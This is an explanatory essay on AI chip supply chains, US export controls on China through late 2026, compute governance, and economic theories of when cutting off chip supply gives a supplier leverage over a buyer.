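# Could a dominant producer of AI chips weaponize supply, and what would that mean for compute governance?

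## AI chips, their producers and the idea of governing AI through compute

An AI chip is a processor for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. Developers of the most capable models use tens of thousands of these chips at once, so access to computing power, or "compute", strongly affects who can build advanced AI and how many people can use it.

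Very few firms can make AI chips, and they are based in a handful of countries. A government with legal power over one of these firms can forbid it to sell abroad without a licence, a rule known as an export control. Governments have already used this power against rival states, and researchers who worry about the dangers of AI have proposed using it to make the technology safer. Whether the two uses are compatible depends a good deal on who carries out each step of chip production.

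### From design to data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers lay out circuits with specialised software, and the three largest sellers of that software have a combined share of 74%, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nvidia's own share depends on what is counted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated its share at over 90% of data-centre GPUs, which exclude the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Broader counts are lower, at about 70% of the AI chip market in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) and about three-fifths of AI computing power in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

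AI chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. The research group Epoch AI calculates these in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specifications. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

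Fabrication plants make chips by building up circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. The hardest part is lithography, the printing of the circuit pattern with light. For the finest patterns, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars, so a rival seems unlikely soon. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without these machines, but significantly less efficiently.

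Most of the plants belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It had 75% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher Counterpoint Research, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. That market includes older, simpler chips, so the figure understates TSMC's share of advanced ones. Akimitsu places 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, but that figure comes from 2021 research, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. TSMC also makes the chips that Nvidia's largest customers design for themselves, as Tom's Hardware reported, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

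An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so it needs very fast memory right beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory chips. Three firms make HBM in volume. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

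Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC does about 90% of this too, with a process it calls CoWoS.

The finished chips go into data centres owned mostly by American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most AI developers own few or no chips and rent computing time from the big cloud companies.

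### One producer, several vetoes

The dominant producer of AI chips is currently a group of friendly governments led by the United States, rather than a single country. The United States has legal power over the chip designers, the owners of most data centres, and the memory maker Micron. The Dutch government has power over lithography, Taiwan's over most fabrication and packaging, and South Korea's over most of the memory. (Taiwan fits awkwardly among the allies, since the United States supports it without formally recognising it as a state.) Each of the four governments could use its own export law to stop its part of the supply chain.

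The United States leads because it also claims authority over foreign factories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, US export controls bar Chinese firms from using overseas plants to make advanced AI chips. They also bar the sale to China of HBM3e, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, as a separate product. Both rules apply to Taiwanese and South Korean companies.

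Any of the four governments could use its veto to badly damage the global output of advanced chips, but none could promise a foreign buyer a steady supply without the cooperation of the others. The vetoes would also take effect at different speeds. If South Korea withheld memory, assembly of new AI chips would slow as soon as stocks ran out. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it already has for as long as spare parts and maintenance lasted, and the main effect would be to stop new factories from opening.

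Measuring market concentration by firm can understate a government's power over supply. Economists commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's figures give scores of 1,410 for cloud computing, 8,100 for packaging and about 10,000 for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Counterpoint's latest memory shares give a score of about 3,900, but SK Hynix and Samsung are subject to the same government. Treating them as one firm raises the score to about 7,200.

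China also holds a veto, although it is outside the chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some semiconductors need. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. The countries that lead in AI chips therefore depend on their main rival for at least one raw material, and China has shown that it will use that dependence.

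### Compute governance

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI by tracking, limiting or attaching conditions to the hardware it needs. Sastry and eighteen colleagues gave the idea its standard form in February 2024. The group came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

The argument for governing AI through compute starts from a difference between chips and the other inputs to AI. Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are published anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A trained model is also information, which a thief can copy. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Compute also matters a great deal to a model's performance. The compute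 used to train notable AI models had been doubling about every six months since around 2010, and using more of it had reliably improved performance.

Sastry and colleagues then rest the case for governing compute on four properties.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, with the electricity supply and cooling to match. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and only around 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images show most such buildings but not what the computers inside are doing, and a determined owner might hide a data centre underground or split a training run among many sites.

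Compute is excludable because whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one person's work also cannot do another's at the same time. A government that decides who may buy or rent chips therefore largely decides who has compute.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and read their speed off the specifications, which lets them write rules with numerical thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required American companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold is at best a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same operations and a small model built for one harmful purpose could fall below any sensible threshold.

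The supply chain for compute is concentrated. This makes it much easier for regulators to use compute's other properties, because they can oversee a few sellers instead of finding every buyer. Data centres are easy to spot and chips are easy to count no matter who makes them, but concentration depends on the market, and new producers could end it. While it lasts, it gives power to the governments with jurisdiction over the producers, and those governments have aims besides safety.

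Sastry and colleagues see three main uses for compute in governing AI:

- Visibility: finding out who trains and runs large models, for example through an international registry of chips or reports from cloud companies.
- Allocation: steering compute towards beneficial projects, or changing who has it and how fast AI advances.
- Enforcement: stopping those who break the rules, whether by cutting off their compute or through limits built into the chips.

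The nineteen authors disagreed considerably about which of these measures would be desirable. They argued that rules on the use of finished models will not be enough for the most severe risks, because copies of a model are easy to spread and hard to find, and that a regulator who wants to act earlier has to monitor the inputs. But they warned that compute controls could concentrate power, expose private and commercial information, and push buyers to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

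### Denial, coercion and rationing

One of their examples of compute governance already in force was the US control on chip exports to China. This differs greatly from a safety registry, but it relies on the same properties of the hardware. A supplier state, meaning a government with legal power over a good that others must import, might withhold chips for three different reasons.

Denial is restricting supply to limit what the buyer can do. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most AI-relevant chips, and the equipment for making them, to Chinese organisations. It aimed to slow China's technological and, above all, military advance. Coercion is using a restriction on supply, or the threat of one, to change the buyer's behaviour. In 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed the United States to make it change its policy towards Israel. Rationing is allocating a scarce good by rule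 instead of by price. A government would be rationing if, in a shortage, it told its chipmakers to fill domestic orders before foreign ones.

To "weaponize" supply is to use it to coerce another state or deny it a capability. Rationing need not do either, even if the foreign buyer ends up with just as few chips. One way to tell the three apart is by what would end the restriction. A coerced buyer can regain its supply by meeting the supplier's demands. A buyer under denial has no such option, because the supplier objects to its having the capability at all. If the rationing only reflects a shortage, the buyer has to wait until production catches up with demand.

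Real policies are often mixed, and outsiders can't easily check the motive. A rule that puts home customers first is much easier to defend in a shortage, and it could also be a very effective way to deprive a rival of chips. Shortages have been normal in this industry for some years. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. TSMC's advanced packaging has been in short supply since 2023. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects this shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027, even though TSMC plans to expand its capacity by more than 60%.

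## How the United States restricts chip supply today

The United States, the leading supplier state, has limited AI chip sales to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the limits many times. It rarely needs a new law to do so, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government decide which goods need an export licence, which countries the requirement covers and which applications to refuse. Officials can change these decisions without prior notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, does most of the work.

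### The legal machinery

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same score. Chips designed for data centres need a licence if they score 4,800 or more.

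Chip designers have responded to numerical export limits by making chips that fall just under them. The first version of the US rule, in October 2022, restricted only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. According to the National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller chips. Nvidia then released the H20, which scores about 2,370 TPP, just under one of the new limits of 2,400.

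Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who owns the buyer. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to Macau or to anywhere in BIS's Country Group D:5, which covers places under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that exporters also need a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, wherever outside the United States the chips are going. For example, they need one to supply a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore.

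BIS then judges each application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it almost always refuses. Under "case-by-case" review, officials have wide discretion over each sale. The government can therefore open or close a market without changing the performance thresholds, and it has done so more than once since 2025.

These rules would achieve little if they covered only exports from the United States, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US export law to a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools, so TSMC needs a US licence to send a restricted AI chip from Taiwan to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. The version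 of the rule for advanced chips covers shipments to every country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Chip plants must also check their customers. If BIS has not approved the designer of an advanced logic chip, the plant must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to show this for designers in countries that need licences. Without these checks, a Chinese firm could get round the rules by designing its own AI chip and ordering it from a foreign factory under another company's name.

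Controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for the buyer to replace the chips it can no longer import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such tools from the start, and in December 2024 its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended its authority over equipment made abroad. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 organisations, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that exporters need a special licence to sell to. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes how American toolmakers kept part of their business because BIS let them continue supplying less advanced plants under strict conditions.

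### From the first controls to a worldwide system

The export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stated aim was to deny China these goods, mainly for military reasons, and the United States did not name any concession that China could make to restore supply. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to block Chinese companies and protect American dominance in technology.

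In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the system worldwide. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen destinations, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, had the easiest access. According to JD Supra, some buyers there had to promise not to pass chips on outside the group or rent out their computing power there. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the chips left. China and the other embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial.

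Most of the world fell between these tiers. A typical country in the middle could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not need a licence, and companies that met security standards could apply for a status that allowed them far more.

The stated aim was again denial, but BIS also offered large clusters of the best chips to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. This was compute governance by a supplier state on a scale that no government had tried before, and it reflected the supplier's own foreign policy, so an Indian or Swiss company would have faced a limit that a Norwegian one would not.

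Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. That month, after chipmakers and partner governments objected, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months. Meanwhile, exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them, and BIS was still issuing guidance on this in 2026.

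### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The chip was still below the thresholds, but BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular product by notifying the company. Nvidia took a loss of about $4.5 billion on inventory and orders. The official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, so the stated aim was to deny China that capability.

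Three months later the government reversed its decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, and he argued that the United States should keep Chinese developers using American technology. Officials had introduced the restriction on national security grounds, then gave it up in a trade deal. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. Some lawyers asked whether this amounted to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

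The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It has about the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the H20 at about a sixth of the H200's power. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chips qualify for this review if they score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

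A seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The easier review also applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and direct shipments from there to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips must therefore first go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch. Tang and Tran note that this detour lets the government collect a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country. A tariff on imports probably has a stronger legal basis than the payment for the H20, though both raise money from the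 same trade.

BIS said it aimed to keep the United States technologically superior, and that the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's. This denies China much less than the 2022 controls did, because it would let China build up a very large stock of chips as long as the American one was larger. Tang and Tran cited an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year. They found it unclear whether the United States wanted to cap Chinese capability, slow it down, or merely influence how it develops. Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but according to the memo there was no sign that China had slowed its effort to replace them. The Chinese government was reportedly approving imports selectively,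 in some cases only if the buyer also bought domestic chips.

The reversals have also affected allied countries whose firms are in the supply chain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that it makes planning very hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. It also argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both made the mistake of seeing advanced chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with.

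### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules applied to shipments of hardware, but a company can use chips without owning them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese firms could therefore rent Nvidia's top chips by the hour in Thai or Malaysian data centres without breaking American law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

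The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. It puts a condition on the chips without restricting the renting itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The condition still applies after the sale, so a data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

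"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have around 40,000 TPP each, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. This is very little compared with the tens of thousands of chips that leading AI developers use. At their full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report a model.

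A threshold this low makes sense because customers can divide their work. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a developer could spread a job over ten clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth of the size of job that worries regulators. BIS has partly addressed this by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as one. As written, the rule still seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run many experiments or serve many users.

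BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media. These systems can run on the same chips as other AI models, so a data centre operator will have to know what its customers use the chips for as well as who they are.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. So an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The stated reason is security, but the exemption gives American firms a commercial advantage.

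The stated aim of the restrictions on China is to deny it advanced American chips. BIS wrote that they would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and it cited weapons development and cyberattacks among the dangers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

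That position is hard to reconcile with the H200 policy. The US government will consider allowing Chinese companies to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s to run in China, but it now requires a licence before they can rent the equivalent of 760 H100s in Malaysia. Tang and Tran warned in February that if renting became harder while some chips remained on sale, Chinese firms would probably turn to buying, and perhaps to smuggling.

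The rule's unusual origins may explain part of the mismatch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the writing and direction of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The politics had also shifted a week earlier, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, resigned.

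Members of Congress want to extend the restrictions and write more of them into law, where a president could less easily reverse them. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would state that export-control law covers cloud computing. Tang and Tran thought this could settle whether BIS may restrict foreigners' use of data centres inside the United States, a harder legal question because nobody exports a chip. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that their AI chips remain in authorised places. Nvidia already has software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in.

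### Beijing's charge of coercion

On 17 November the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is China's usual term for applying American law to foreign companies, and it fairly describes the foreign direct product rule. Guo also accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification.

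The November rule is not coercion toward China in the sense used here, because the United States set no terms that China could meet to regain access. Guo's other charge, suppressing an industry, is much closer to denial.

The word "coercion" better describes how the United States treats other countries. In the same document, BIS announced that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and listed what they might face: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the export-control system. Their companies could also be added to the Entity List. Malaysia or Thailand can avoid these penalties by policing its data centres to the United States' satisfaction, so the threat is meant to change behaviour. The United States is therefore coercing the five countries to help deny chips to China.

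The United States has used chips with China more for bargaining than for coercion, as it did with the H20 in 2025. China can bargain with restrictions of its own. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the November rule, but it also asked for talks. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they left the chip dispute unresolved. Days later, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026). It was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. The wider trade truce is due to end in January 2027, a month before existing data centres must have their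 licences.

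## When a cut-off gives a supplier power over a buyer

The United States can stop most AI chips from reaching a buyer, but that alone does not give it power over the buyer. Power here means the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A buyer that loses its supply might find another seller, make the product itself or accept the loss. Political scientists and economists have tried to work out when a buyer will give in instead.

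### Trade, networks and hubs

The modern theory began with the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which sought to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces the question back to Adam Smith. Smith knew that trade could make one country politically dependent on another, but he blamed bad trade policy. He expected free trade to run "in a great number of small channels", so that losing one would hardly matter.

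Hirschman thought that free trade could still leave some countries with power over others. If two countries differ in size, the same trade can be minor for the larger and vital to the smaller, and the larger country can exploit this. The book is about these asymmetries and how a government might manipulate them, as he also makes clear in his later essay *Beyond asymmetry*. To measure dependence, he devised a concentration index for countries' trade, which antitrust officials now apply to firms.

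*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the focus from pairs of countries to networks. Global business tends to gather around hubs because a service with many users is often cheaper or more useful to the next customer. To displace an established hub, a challenger has to persuade a large number of users to leave together. A government with authority over the hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting such a position to gain a bargaining advantage.

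A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks, and by 2016 it handled more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. The United States and its European allies could read this traffic and exclude a country's banks, as long as they agreed. American companies and cables carried much of the world's internet traffic, and US intelligence agencies collected it in bulk, but the United States had no legal means of making those companies shut other states out.

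For chips, the United States has the necessary law and an agency to apply it. Its H200 rules combine both effects by capping what China may buy and making sellers report who uses the chips remotely. But it still depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which share control of the hubs, and Farrell and Newman expect that governments in this position will have to act together.

Their argument was partly aimed at an older school, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, which held that interdependence usually makes countries vulnerable to each other and that lopsided networks even out over time. China's dominance in gallium is some evidence for this view. But mutual dependence can still be very unequal, and a supplier has leverage if a cut-off would hurt the buyer clearly more than the supplier.

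### What a buyer would pay to avoid a cut-off

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model these ideas mathematically. In their *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), the supplier has no legal authority over the foreign government or firm it wants to influence, so the target obeys only if that leaves it better off than losing the supply. The supplier can therefore demand no more than the target would lose by going without the supplier's goods.

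Their 2025 paper gives a formula for the buyer's loss if a supplier cuts off some of its inputs:

loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the buyer's spending that goes to goods the supplier can withhold. σ measures how easily the buyer can replace one input with another, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much output grows when the buyer uses more of everything. The formula holds only if σ is above 1. At 1 or below, losing any input stops production because the others are useless without it.

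Each extra percentage point of a supplier's share adds more to the buyer's loss as the supplier gets closer to a monopoly. If we simplify by applying the formula only to a buyer's spending on AI chips, the logarithm rises from 0.51 to 0.69 when the supplier's share of that spending goes from 40% to 50%, and from 1.90 to 3.00 when it goes from 85% to 95%. The second increase therefore adds about six times as much to the loss as the first. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same property to explain why the United States relies so much on financial sanctions. The United States and its allies supply over 80% or 90% of many countries' foreign financial services.

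The same paper finds that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports a finding by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. These estimates cover whole economies, so they could easily miss the leverage from a single product such as AI chips.

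A buyer's spending on an input can be a poor guide to its importance. Akimitsu points out that a rise in the price of an upstream material barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the material is such a small part of that cost. The danger is that the material will become unavailable. In the formula, a cheap input has a small Ω, so cutting it off does serious damage only if σ is close to 1 or below it. Barrot and Sauvagnat, whom Akimitsu cites, likewise found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers lost most if the input was specific to them and hard to replace.

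Substitutes also become easier to find over time, so the supplier's leverage depends on how long the buyer needs to replace what it has lost. Clayton and his co-authors use ASML's lithography machines as an example. Withholding them from China is a powerful threat only as long as China cannot buy or build a close substitute.

None of this is enough to give a supplier power if the buyer doubts that the supplier will carry out its threat, or that complying will prevent a cut-off. Suppose the buyer would lose L in a cut-off, and puts the chance of one at p if it refuses a demand and q if it complies. Complying then reduces its expected loss by (p − q) × L, so it should refuse any demand that would leave it worse off by more than that.

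A threat can fail because p is low. Cutting off a customer usually hurts the supplier too, so the buyer may doubt that the supplier will do it. Clayton and colleagues note that a supplier with many customers has a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, because its other customers will be watching. Combining several penalties can also make a threat stronger, as in the American warning in November to countries that tolerate evasion.

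A threat can also fail because q is high. If p is 0.9, the buyer would give up as much as 80% of L to keep its supply when q is 0.1, but at most 20% when q is 0.7. The American reversals over the H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule have probably raised q for many buyers. A government has little reason to make concessions for access if it cannot rely on the rules lasting a year.

### Why chips are not like oil

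In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's formula, buyers use up their inputs as they go. This suits oil, which an economy burns every day, so an embargo starts to hurt within weeks as stocks run down. But AI chips are durable. A buyer that gets no new ones keeps its existing computing power but cannot add more.

Oil and chips also differ in a way that favours the chip supplier. Farrell and Newman observe that many countries sell oil, on a market liquid enough to have no single point of control. An embargoed oil buyer can usually find another seller, but a buyer of advanced AI chips mostly cannot. A chip cut-off is therefore harder to evade than an oil cut-off, though it takes longer to hurt the buyer.

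A chip cut-off hurts a buyer more the faster everyone else is adding chips. If the buyer starts with a share s of the world's AI compute, and everyone else's stock multiplies by g each year, its share after t years is s / (s + (1 − s) × gᵗ). If the others' stock triples every year, a buyer that starts with 10% falls to 3.6% after one year and 1.2% after two. If their stock grows by 30% a year, the buyer still has 6.2% after two years.

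The actual rate is much closer to tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. More recent Epoch AI data put the growth in quarterly additions at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The stock is growing slightly faster than additions for now. If additions keep growing at this pace, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, then settle towards 2.5-fold a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the buyer's share falls to 4.3% after one year and 1.7% after two. It halves in about ten months, whereas at 30% growth halving would take almost three years.

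A buyer can slow this by making its own chips, as China is doing. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, even counting chips with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than public estimates suggest (800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027). Huawei's output would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's grows faster.

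The table applies these percentages to the hypothetical buyer, assuming that Nvidia provides three-fifths of everyone else's new compute.

| Yearly growth of everyone else's stock | Buyer's own production | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | None | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 2.5-fold | None | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 1.3-fold | None | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| 2.5-fold | 1% of Nvidia's | 4.6% | 2.2% |
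| 2.5-fold | 4% of Nvidia's | 5.6% | 3.7% |

The longer a cut-off lasts, the more the buyer's own production matters. Chips from before the cut-off soon make up a tiny part of the world's stock, and the buyer's share of that stock moves towards its share of new production. If the buyer makes 4% as much compute as Nvidia, its share approaches about 2.3%, whether it started with 10% or 30%. To keep a 10% share, it would have to make almost a fifth as much compute as Nvidia, more than four times Huawei's estimated limit for 2026.

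These figures are shares, and a country's share can fall without the country losing any ability. World AI compute passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At full theoretical speed, a tenth of that, 1.5 million, could perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, in about 19 hours. Those chips would be just as fast two years into a cut-off. A country that wants AI for its hospitals and factories could therefore manage for quite a while on the chips it has, but one that wants to keep up with the leading developers would be in trouble much sooner.

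The share calculation may understate that trouble. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. A rival lab that started level with OpenAI and got no more chips would have a quarter as much after one year and a sixteenth after two. Its old chips would also become relatively expensive to run, because OpenAI's electricity capacity only tripled each year, which means it got about a third more computing from each unit of power every year. However, the leading labs do not use most of the world's compute, so a government under a cut-off could redirect chips from other uses to its best developers, though only once.

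A buyer that rents its compute is in nearly the same position as an oil importer, because it loses all of that compute at once if the provider closes its account. The November rule on remote access therefore acts faster than a ban on sales. If a maker could switch off its chips remotely, even buyers that own their chips would face the same risk.

### How leverage wears out

A supplier that uses its leverage tends to lose it, because buyers adapt. Clayton and colleagues distinguish adjustments a buyer makes after a cut-off, such as finding another seller, from those it makes beforehand because it expects a cut-off. These early adjustments can reduce a supplier's leverage even if it has never carried out a threat.

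The formula suggests that the buyer can reduce its potential loss without replacing much of its supply. If it cuts the supplier's share of its chip spending from 95% to 85%, the logarithm falls from 3.00 to 1.90, and its potential loss drops by more than a third. A modest, subsidized domestic industry can therefore be worth far more to a government than one would expect from its sales. The buyer can also stockpile chips, which works better than stockpiling most goods because chips keep working for years, though newer models gradually outclass them.

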